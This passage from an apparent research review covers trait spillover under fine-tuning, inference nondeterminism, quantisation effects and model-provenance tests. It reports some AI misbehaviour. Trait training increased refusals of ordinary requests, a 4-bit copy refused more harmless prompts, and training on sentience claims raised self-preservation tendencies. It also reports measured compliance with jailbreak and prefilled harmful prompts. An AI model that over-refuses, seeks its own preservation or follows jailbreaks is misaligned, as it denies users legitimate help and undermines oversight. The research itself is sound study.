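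This may explain why the results differ from those of Ji and colleagues, who found that more positive training led to a faster fall. Their harmful examples were of the same kind as their test questions, and on that kind of test the OpenAI model also lost most of what the untreated model lost. Ji and colleagues also used a different type and amount of training, supervised fine-tuning on at most 10,000 examples.

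Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the beneficial traits. The other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. They did use a matched model when testing harmful prompts. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the matched model's average score fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. But that experiment changed only the prompt, and a trait that persists under a harmful prompt may still be lost in further training.

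The trait training also made the model refuse more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of the questions in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the matched model, and 2.7 per cent of ordinary chat requests, compared with 1.5 per cent. Some of the extra refusals were probably appropriate, since many of the alignment tests involve unsafe requests. The improvement remained when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered, so refusals do not account for all of it.

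### When training one trait changes another

Breeders who select for one trait often change others, which geneticists call a correlated response. Hunter and colleagues measured the equivalent in models, which they call spillover. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score after training on A. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes the supervised fine-tuning experiment as 2 × 24 × 24, because the researchers could train each of 24 traits up or down and then measure all 24. The published analysis covers downward training for only seven traits.

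The researchers also tried to raise each trait with a system prompt, with a few examples in the prompt, and with reinforcement learning that used the trait's score as the reward. Across all successful runs, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended trait.

Some of the changes would be hard to guess. Training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, averaged over the three models. Training a model to claim sentience raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10, and training on duty-based ethics raised it by 0.57. The models trained on cooperation also became less agreeable and less caring towards users, whereas in people cooperative behaviour is associated with agreeableness.

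Some traits change together. A factor analysis found three groups of such traits, which accounted for about half of the variance and were nearly the same in all three models. The first contains narcissism, power-seeking, sycophancy, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. In the second, agreeableness and care for others change in the opposite direction from punitiveness and spite. The third contains honesty and humility, cooperation and duty-based ethics.

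The table below shows how well various predictors matched the spillover from supervised fine-tuning.

| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the model to show trait A | 0.58 |
| Drift, the average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Neutral tuning | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
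| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

The best predictor requires training another model first. Part of its success may also come from the data, because all three models trained on the same example answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of them. Those answers could pass on some of Claude's traits, as in distillation. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues had three different models write the examples for a Llama student. The student's traits shifted towards the writer's with a correlation of 0.90 for one writer and 0.71 for another. The correlation for the third was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

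Drift predicts spillover as well as a system prompt does, even though it doesn't account for which trait the model is learning. Much of what looks like a link between two traits is therefore a general change that almost any fine-tuning produces in that model. If training Qwen3.5-9B for cooperation reduces its care for users, the reduction may mostly come from losing the effects of the later stages of its original training.

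Before the data came out, the team invited outsiders to predict the results. According to megasilverfist, the best outside entry, Quine, scored 0.36 against a highest achievable score of 0.85. It left 672 predictions blank, and counting them as predictions of no change lowers the score to 0.28. This is clearly better than chance, but much too inaccurate for a developer to rely on when choosing what to test.

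With reinforcement learning, the reverse effect was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.56. A short calculation suggests a reason. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the average scores for two traits, as functions of the model's weights. Reinforcement learning that rewards A moves the weights along the gradient ∇*s*_A, so a small step of size η changes the score for B by about

η ∇*s*_A · ∇*s*_B

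Rewarding trait B changes trait A by the same amount as rewarding A changes B. Supervised fine-tuning, however, follows the gradient of the loss on particular answers. Answers that demonstrate A also have a tone, a length and a subject, all of which may affect B, so there is no reason to expect fine-tuning for A to change B by the same amount as fine-tuning for B changes A.

Other studies have found spillover in political and philosophical attitudes. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers about economics moved its views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste in the same direction. Training on food safety made it agree more often with users' false beliefs about health. Putting the same examples in the prompt shifted its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by less. *Understanding LLM generalization through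 fine-tuning* reports that such ideological shifts weaken on questions further from the training data, but still affect results on a test of gender bias. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reinforcement learning on that game made Kimi K2.6 more favourable to causal decision theory, a theory of rational choice, in abstract discussion.

Fine-tuning a model on one trait can also fail to shift a related trait as expected. In the United States, support for certain sports teams correlates with political opinion, so training a model to prefer one of those teams might be expected to shift its political views. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that the predicted shifts did not occur.

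### Survival depends on the tuning data

A trait that survives one fine-tuning dataset may disappear under another. If *s* is the model's score for the trait and *L* is the loss on the new data, a small training step changes the score by about

−η ∇*s* · ∇*L*

The trait survives the step if this product is close to zero, which depends on the dataset because each dataset has its own ∇*L*. If a trait depends only on weight *a* and a dataset's loss depends only on weight *b*, the trait will survive any amount of training on that dataset, but a few steps on data that change *a* could remove it. In real models, traits depend on many weights and the gradients change during training, but whether a trait survives still depends on the data.

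These results may not hold for fine-tuning that targets a trait directly. The two datasets that Itzhak and colleagues swapped, Flan and Tulu-2, teach models to follow instructions in general and were not meant to reduce cognitive biases. Thousands of examples of unbiased choices might remove the biases that survived them. Jagadeesh and colleagues' result comes from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and a dataset that rewarded deception directly might damage honesty much more.

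The prompt used for testing can also make a lost trait seem to have survived, just as it hid the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' students. The online post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* discusses a model fine-tuned on harmful examples that all have the same system prompt. A tester who uses a different prompt may see little of the new behaviour and wrongly conclude that the parent's good behaviour survived training.

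The table below summarises how well each type of trait survives fine-tuning. The ratings in the last column reflect the amount and variety of evidence, not the size of the effect.

| Type of trait | What happened under further training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of cognitive biases | Followed the base more than the data across general instruction datasets | Moderate: four bases in Itzhak and colleagues, but no data aimed at removing the biases |
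| Sentence patterns learned from a teacher | Persisted through later training in every descendant studied | Moderate: one teacher, studied by Jang and colleagues |
| Safe or positive answers learned from a few thousand examples | Fell quickly under opposite examples | Moderate: several small, older models in Ji and colleagues |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Weakened slightly in Qwen3.5-9B under neutral data, and more under training for other traits | Thin: few datasets and one seed per trait in Hunter and colleagues |
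| Care for the user | Fell in Qwen3.5-9B, towards the level of its base | Thin: one pair of models in Hunter and colleagues |
| Broad beneficial traits from reinforcement learning | Mostly persisted outside medicine after training on bad medical advice, but medical answers became much worse | Thin: one harmful dataset and no matched control in Jagadeesh and colleagues |
| Political outlook | Shifted after training on slanted economics answers, but not as predicted after training on sports preferences | Thin: few datasets, and no general rule for which ones cause a shift |

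## Comparing copies and re-runs of the same model

Copies of one model often give different answers to the same question. Anyone comparing a parent model with its child needs to know how large these differences are, because they can be mistaken for effects of training.

### What identical weights guarantee

If computers did arithmetic exactly, two identical copies of a model given the same prompt could produce different answers only because tokens are chosen at random. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

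Running the same model repeatedly on the same prompt at temperature zero often produces different outputs. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

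The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change. When the lab used routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the improved version of these routines took 42 seconds and the usual ones took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for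 running models, built on this work.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the output, especially in models that write out long reasoning. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the same research found that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 set-ups, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

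The inference engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the model, can make a larger difference. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same weights and prompts on the same hardware with several engines. A small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5 per cent on school mathematics with the reference engine and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, a popular alternative. For Qwen3 4B, scores on that test differed by at most 0.4 points. Part of the variation between engines came from default settings that a user can correct, so rounding alone does not explain the 16.6-point gap. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) tested each of three models on each of five engines, and attributed roughly 39 per cent of the variability in scores under default settings to the engine.

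Companies also place their own prompts, tools and settings between the user and the weights. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' chat websites and programming interfaces. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the programming interfaces. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the available settings did not reliably close the gap. Since the companies do not reveal which checkpoint answers on the website, different weights may account for some of the gap. For open models, users can choose between hosting companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that these companies differ in the model variants they offer and in how much text they accept.

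### Why quantised copies keep their accuracy but change their answers

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared quantised models with their originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips. Accuracy can hide flips because it depends only on the difference between the two kinds:

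change in accuracy = *P*(wrong → right) − *P*(right → wrong)

flip rate = *P*(wrong → right) + *P*(right → wrong)

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a similar table of outcomes to prove that two models with equal accuracy can give different answers. If each model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly, both might be right on as few as 20 per cent of them.

The two kinds of flip nearly cancel, even though only one of the three other options can correct a wrong answer to a four-option question. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so rounding changes them more often. In Llama 2 70B, one 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The copy loses 30 right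 answers and changes about 53 wrong ones, and if a third of those land on the right option, it gains 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have flipped. In practice, the gains and losses are usually closer, because a changed wrong answer lands on the right option more than a third of the time.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this explanation into a formula. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin *m*, the probability that the decision changes is

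*P*(change) = Φ(−|*m*|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50 per cent when the two choices are tied, 16 per cent when the margin equals σ, and 2 per cent when it is twice σ. In tests on reward models, which score answers for use in training, between 89 and 100 per cent of the changes occurred at margins below 2σ, though the formula predicted somewhat too many changes overall. In one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37 per cent of decisions and moved accuracy by 0.07 points, because 94 changes in one direction almost cancelled 96 in the other.

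The same pattern holds for single tokens. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Where the most probable token had only a small lead, compression pushed towards a change of token about as often as away from it. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the total variation distance (median ratio 1.05), which is ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the original's and the copy's probabilities for each token.

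Judging how much of this is due to quantisation requires knowing how many decisions change without it. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two models that choose from fixed options on the same 2,400 questions. Restarting the server changed between 0 and 22 decisions, and changing the engine changed 6 to 16. Rounding to 8 bits changed 21 to 51, which overlaps slightly with the range for restarts, and rounding to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the bigger model got six fewer right than the original, but 436 of its decisions were worse.

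### Safety, long texts and languages

People often run 4-bit copies of a model on phones and laptops after testing only the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether such copies still refuse the same requests, using three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study's 8-bit copies worded most replies differently from the originals, and the judged outcome changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly.

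The 4-bit copies changed in different directions. Given jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In another test, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0 per cent of cases and its 4-bit copy in 24.2 per cent. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change in either test.

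Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. The 4-bit copy has weights *W* + *E*, where *W* is the original weights and *E* is the rounding error. Kaya built models with weights *W* + *aE* for several values of *a*. Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points at *a* = ½ and by 17.8 at *a* = 2. At *a* = −1 it rose by 3.7, which could be noise. Six random errors of the same size moved it by up to 7 points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. The direction of the change therefore depended mainly on the particular rounding error. Another common 4-bit format, with a different rounding error, did not significantly affect either of the models that had changed. The results of a safety test on one 4-bit copy may therefore not hold for another copy of the same model.

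Quantisation can do more damage when the input is long. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Average losses at 8 bits were below 1 point. With one 4-bit method, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a test of finding facts in long texts in many languages, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Losses at 4 bits were generally larger outside English. With the most damaging method, they averaged 14 points in other widely written languages, whereas losses in English never exceeded 4.6 points with any method. But lower precision does not always do more harm. *OWL* (2025), which tests how well models recall passages from novels across languages, found that a 4-bit Llama 3.1 model often matched the unquantised original on one of the tasks.

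### Testing whether two services run the same model

Someone who uses a hosted model usually cannot inspect its weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a statistical test that needs only its answers. The user collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights, then tests whether both sets could have come from one probability distribution. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

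MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two reference answers to a prompt, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the service, and *k* measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources at 9. Before scaling, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could produce such a value, the user can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

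With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked copies. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 was much harder to detect. When a model had been fine-tuned on computer code, the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, and did so more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It always distinguished models from different families, but missed about a quarter of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

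In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama services from nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A difference of this kind may come from quantisation, a hidden prompt or a faulty setting, and the test does not identify the cause. It also does not show whether a particular trait has changed, since differences in wording alone can produce a positive result. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions. It also warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful.

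### What recurs when a model is trained again

Re-runs of a model use the same training procedure with different random seeds. Earlier research had found large differences between such runs on some difficult language tests. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) then released 25 re-runs of BERT, an early language model from Google, and introduced a statistical method for calculating the uncertainty of results from several pretraining seeds.

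van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They trained nine new versions of the Pythia model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which made ten runs per size with the originals. Average accuracy was similar across seeds. The runs also learned in similar phases, with most information about grammar and meaning appearing in the activations between about 2 and 20 billion tokens.

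Answers to individual questions varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. It settled at around 0.5. On four-option questions with chance agreement of 25 per cent, that means matching answers on 62.5 per cent of questions. Larger, more accurate models would probably agree more often, because two models that are nearly always right must usually give the same answer.

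In two of the ten runs at the largest size, training loss jumped suddenly and final accuracy was unusually low. Anyone who had trained only one of these two could have mistaken the failure for a property of the training recipe, and collecting more answers from copies of that model would not have corrected the mistake. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from small, unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias, but they did not test this explanation.

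### A ladder of comparison

The table below orders comparisons by how much the models share, from most to least. The example for different recipes comes from Chang and colleagues' experiment with 25 sets of pretraining data.

| Comparison | Example | What stayed the same | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, prompt and conditions | Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers with a fixed order of addition | Every token | Nothing |
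| Same weights, other conditions | The same prompt with varying batch sizes | Feynman's date of birth | The wording after the 102nd token |
| Quantised copy | Kaya's 8-bit copies | The rate of harmful replies, within the margin of error | The wording of most replies, and the outcome on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts |
| Re-run | van der Wal and colleagues' ten seeds per size | Average accuracy, except in two failed runs | Many individual answers |
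| Other recipe | Models pretrained on different data | Much of the pattern of which harmful requests succeed | How often they succeed |

A trait such as the tendency to refuse could be stable across a model's 8-bit copies but vary across re-runs of its training. Llama 3.2 3B and its 8-bit copy complied with jailbreak prompts at about the same rate, though the 4-bit copy's rate was ten points lower. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the rate at which models failed to refuse also varied between pretraining runs on the same data.

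Differences do not always grow from one level to the next in this order. The distilled DeepSeek model lost 16.6 points from a change of engine alone, far more than most models lose from 4-bit rounding. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the original varies under the same conditions before they attribute a difference to quantisation or training. When Kaya used random sampling with Llama 3.2 3B, two sets of replies from the original weights had different outcomes on 18.9 per cent of prompts, close to the 19.4 per cent between the original and the 4-bit copy.

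## Family resemblance among released models

Researchers who train their own models know how those models are related. For released models, they have to either rely on developers' reports or infer the ancestry from the models' weights and output.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from tags that developers attach to their models. One kind of tag names the model that a fine-tuned model started from, and following these tags gives chains of up to nearly 40 generations. They also collected other metadata, such as each model's licence, languages and task, and the model cards (pages of documentation) that about two thirds of the models have.

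To compare two models, they turned each one's metadata into a list of numbers, *v*, with one entry for each common term. The entry is the number of times the term appears, weighted so that rarer terms count for more. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (‖*v*₁‖ ‖*v*₂‖)

Fine-tuned models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and siblings were more alike than parent and child. If each tag had a 15 per cent chance of changing at random at each step, a child would share 85 per cent of its parent's tags, but two siblings would share only about 72 per cent (0.85²), plus the few that happened to change in the same way. Siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

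For any one trait, the mutation rate between a parent with the set of values *t*ₚ and a child with the set *t*₍c₎ is

*m* = 1 − |*t*ₚ ∩ *t*₍c₎| / |*t*ₚ ∪ *t*₍c₎|

If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, *m* is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. A model has only one licence, so for licences *m* is either 0 or 1. Licences changed in 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and tasks in 23 per cent.

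Most of these changes followed a consistent direction. Licences tended to change from restrictive company terms, such as those for Google's Gemma models, to permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. The researchers found an ordering of the 20 most common licences that 84 per cent of licence changes followed. Derived models listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes favoured English. Their model cards were about half as long as their parents', and about 30 per cent of the cards contained phrases such as "automatically generated".

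Licences, listed languages, tags and documentation mostly describe what people did when they uploaded a model. A licence has no effect on what the model writes, and a child model that lists only English may still answer in French as well as its parent does. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from fine-tuning software that fills in the same tags and documentation for every user. Model family trees are useful for finding related models to test, but similar metadata is not evidence that behaviour is inherited.

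### How image understanding spreads

Metadata is more informative about abilities that require a particular design. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same dataset to study vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The table shows how often a child had a vision-language tag, depending on its parent.

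| Parent | How the child was made | Children tagged as vision-language | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | Fine-tuning | 50 of 22,928 | 0.22% |
| Text model | Merging | 12 of 11,594 | 0.10% |
| Text model | Quantisation | 14 of 10,487 | 0.13% |
| Vision-language model | Fine-tuning | 1,005 of 1,526 | 65.9% |

Biologists call it a founder effect when a few early members shape a whole population. Cebrian applies the term to the fine-tuning of one vision-language model from another, where the three most used parents accounted for 48.9 per cent of the recorded links. Vision-language models became common in the main open families in 2024 and 2025, but the rate of conversion from fine-tuned text models stayed close to zero, so an increase in such conversions cannot explain the rise. The delay between a family's first text model and its first vision-language model ranged from about one month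 for Gemma to about 26 months for GLM.

The low rates are unsurprising, because ordinary fine-tuning does not give a text model the component needed to process images. Developers who add one often publish the result as a new model. About 60 per cent of the vision-language models had no recorded parent, but many such models reuse the weights of a text model, so the language part may have an ancestor that the tags omit. The 65.9 per cent probably understates inheritance, because fine-tuning rarely removes the image component and many of the remaining children may have a different task tag.

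### Building a tree from model output

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics to build family trees from what models write. In their analogy, a prompt corresponds to a gene and each possible continuation to an allele, a variant of that gene. The method has five steps:

1. **Prompts.** Take 128 fragments of mathematical text or computer code, each cut off after 20 to 100 characters.
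2. **Continuations.** Ask every model to continue each fragment 32 times, and keep the first four characters. Using characters instead of tokens allows a comparison between models that divide words differently.
3. **Similarity.** Estimate *P*(*a* | *g*), the share of a model's continuations of fragment *g* that begin with *a*, and compare two models by

 *S* = Σ *P*₁(*a* | *g*) *P*₂(*a* | *g*) / √[Σ *P*₁(*a* | *g*)² · Σ *P*₂(*a* | *g*)²]

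 where each sum runs over all fragments and continuations.
4. **Distance.** Convert each similarity into a distance, *D* = −log *S*, and put the distances for all pairs of models in a table.
5. **Tree.** Apply neighbour joining, a standard algorithm that repeatedly joins two models or branches that are close to each other compared with their distances from everything else.

Suppose one fragment has two possible continuations. Model A chooses the first 80 per cent of the time, model B 60 per cent and model C 10 per cent. The similarity between A and B is 0.94, which gives a distance of 0.06. Between A and C it is 0.35, which gives a distance of 1.06. The algorithm would place A and B on neighbouring branches.

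Yax and colleagues tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose developers had published the models' ancestry. The method recovered the true tree exactly when it used the mathematical fragments. Five models can form 105 rooted trees with two-way branching, so this result is unlikely to be luck, though it covers only one small family. When the method used the code fragments, it got the branching right but put the root in the wrong place.

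The researchers then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups. OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from three organisations. Their developers had trained them on different versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, so shared data can look like shared ancestry in such a tree.

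Released models also break the method's assumption that common ancestors are absent from the data. Biologists usually build trees for living species whose common ancestors are extinct, but Mistral 7B is still available and appears in the same tree as its descendants. The algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch, so a parent looks like a sibling of its children. Chat services make comparison harder still because they insert hidden text around the prompt, so the models no longer continue the same fragment.

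### Testing whether one model descends from another

A tree always puts each model next to something, even if it has no relatives in the sample. A lineage test instead asks whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give a possible parent *f* and a possible child *g* the same *T* random prompts, and calculate the share on which both produce the same next token:

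μ = (1/*T*) Σ **1**[*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)]

The test compares how often *g* matches *f* with how often *g* matches each of several unrelated control models. It reports that *g* descends from *f* only if *g* matches *f* significantly more often than it matches every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Suppose *g* matches *f* on 60 of 100 prompts and three controls on 35, 42 and 58. The test does not report descent, because 60 is not significantly higher than 58.

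On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent–child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it reported were real. *Witness Overlap* repeated the test on 16 families and got one false positive among 2,400 pairs. Each of those pairs matched a child with the base model of a different family, so the two models were fairly easy to tell apart. Nikolić and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may agree without being related. The controls protect against this only if they share as much training data with *g* as *f* does.

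Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found another weakness in the test by Nikolić and colleagues. When the parent received raw text but many of the suspected children received the same text in a chat format, the test found only 2 per cent of the true pairs at a threshold that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs passed. It worked well when all the models received raw text.

Their own test, Stemma, relies on unusual mistakes, much as scholars trace a manuscript's history through copied errors. The researchers look for multiple-choice questions to which the parent gives the same wrong answer in most orderings of the options. They discard questions on which an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, often makes the same mistake. They then give the suspected child the best 40 questions, each with the options in four different orders. In one example, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave its base model's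 answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the figures were closer, at 32 and 21.

Among 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The unrelated pairs included difficult cases from three groups of Qwen models with similar designs and training. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is still too high for searching a large platform. Someone who tested 100 true descendants and 10,000 unrelated models would expect about 88 correct detections and 100 false alarms.

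With access to the weights, researchers can rule out shared data as an explanation for a resemblance between models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's output. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, so two models initialised independently should have unrelated orders, even if they trained on identical data. A fine-tuned model, however, normally keeps its parent's order.

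The researchers shuffle the units of one model *T* times and measure its similarity to the other model each time. Leaving ties aside, the probability of a result this extreme for independent models is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled versions more similar than the original) / (*T* + 1)

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models are related by checking whether their weights are more similar than when one model's units are shuffled. If none of 999 shuffled versions is more similar, *p* is 0.001. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 design, a faster version of the test identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the related models had trained on 750 billion tokens after being copied from its parent. Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the test by rearranging the model's units. A second test withstands this, but its *p*-values are not guaranteed to be exact. Both tests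 count a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from different random weights, so they cannot detect descent through distillation.

An exact test is also possible without the suspect model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the developer's record of the order of the parent model's training examples. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an independent model trained on the same examples should show no trace of that order.

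Similarity between two models does not show which came first. *Witness Overlap* uses a third member of the family to infer the order. Different fine-tuning runs usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the paths from a parent to two of its children meet at about a right angle, with a cosine near 0. From one child, the paths to the parent and to the sibling both undo that child's own training, so they point in more similar directions. If the two runs moved the weights equally far, the cosine between these paths is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Of the two models being compared, the one with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent. This rule was right in 95.3 per cent of decisions about parent–child pairs from the 16 families.

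### Writing style and its sources

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written an answer. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9 per cent after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so much of the difference lies in word choice. Accuracy stayed above 91 per cent when another model had paraphrased the answers or translated them into Chinese, but fell to 58.1 per cent when it had summarised them.

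A model's recognisable style does not reliably indicate its ancestry. The same kind of classifier distinguished the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a parent and its child, with 96.8 per cent accuracy. Two further experiments show that style depends partly on fine-tuning data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT conversations, which reduced the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They then fine-tuned one Qwen base separately on answers from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma, and the classifier distinguished the two resulting models with 98.9 per cent accuracy.

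In these experiments, a model's writing style depended much more on its fine-tuning text than on its base model, while the cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied came mostly from the base model. Because two traits of one model can come from different sources, a family tree built from writing style may not match one built from biases.

Sun and colleagues also left one model at a time out of the classifier's training and recorded which of the remaining models the classifier attributed the omitted model's answers to. It attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's text, but the classifier had to choose one of the remaining models, and ChatGPT may have had the least distinctive style among them.

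### Shared mistakes without shared weights

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Counting only errors matters because any two accurate models agree on most questions. Among 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average agreement was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

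The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds. For the Hugging Face models, with the other features held constant, the main terms are

agreement = 0.398 + 0.066 (same company) + 0.076 (same architecture) + 0.014*a*₁ + 0.013*a*₂ + 0.023*a*₁*a*₂

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. Two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, have a predicted agreement of 39.8 per cent, about three times the random rate. If they share a company and an architecture, the prediction rises to 54.0 per cent. But two models that share neither reach 54.4 per cent if both are two standard deviations more accurate than average. High agreement between two good models is therefore weak evidence that they are related.

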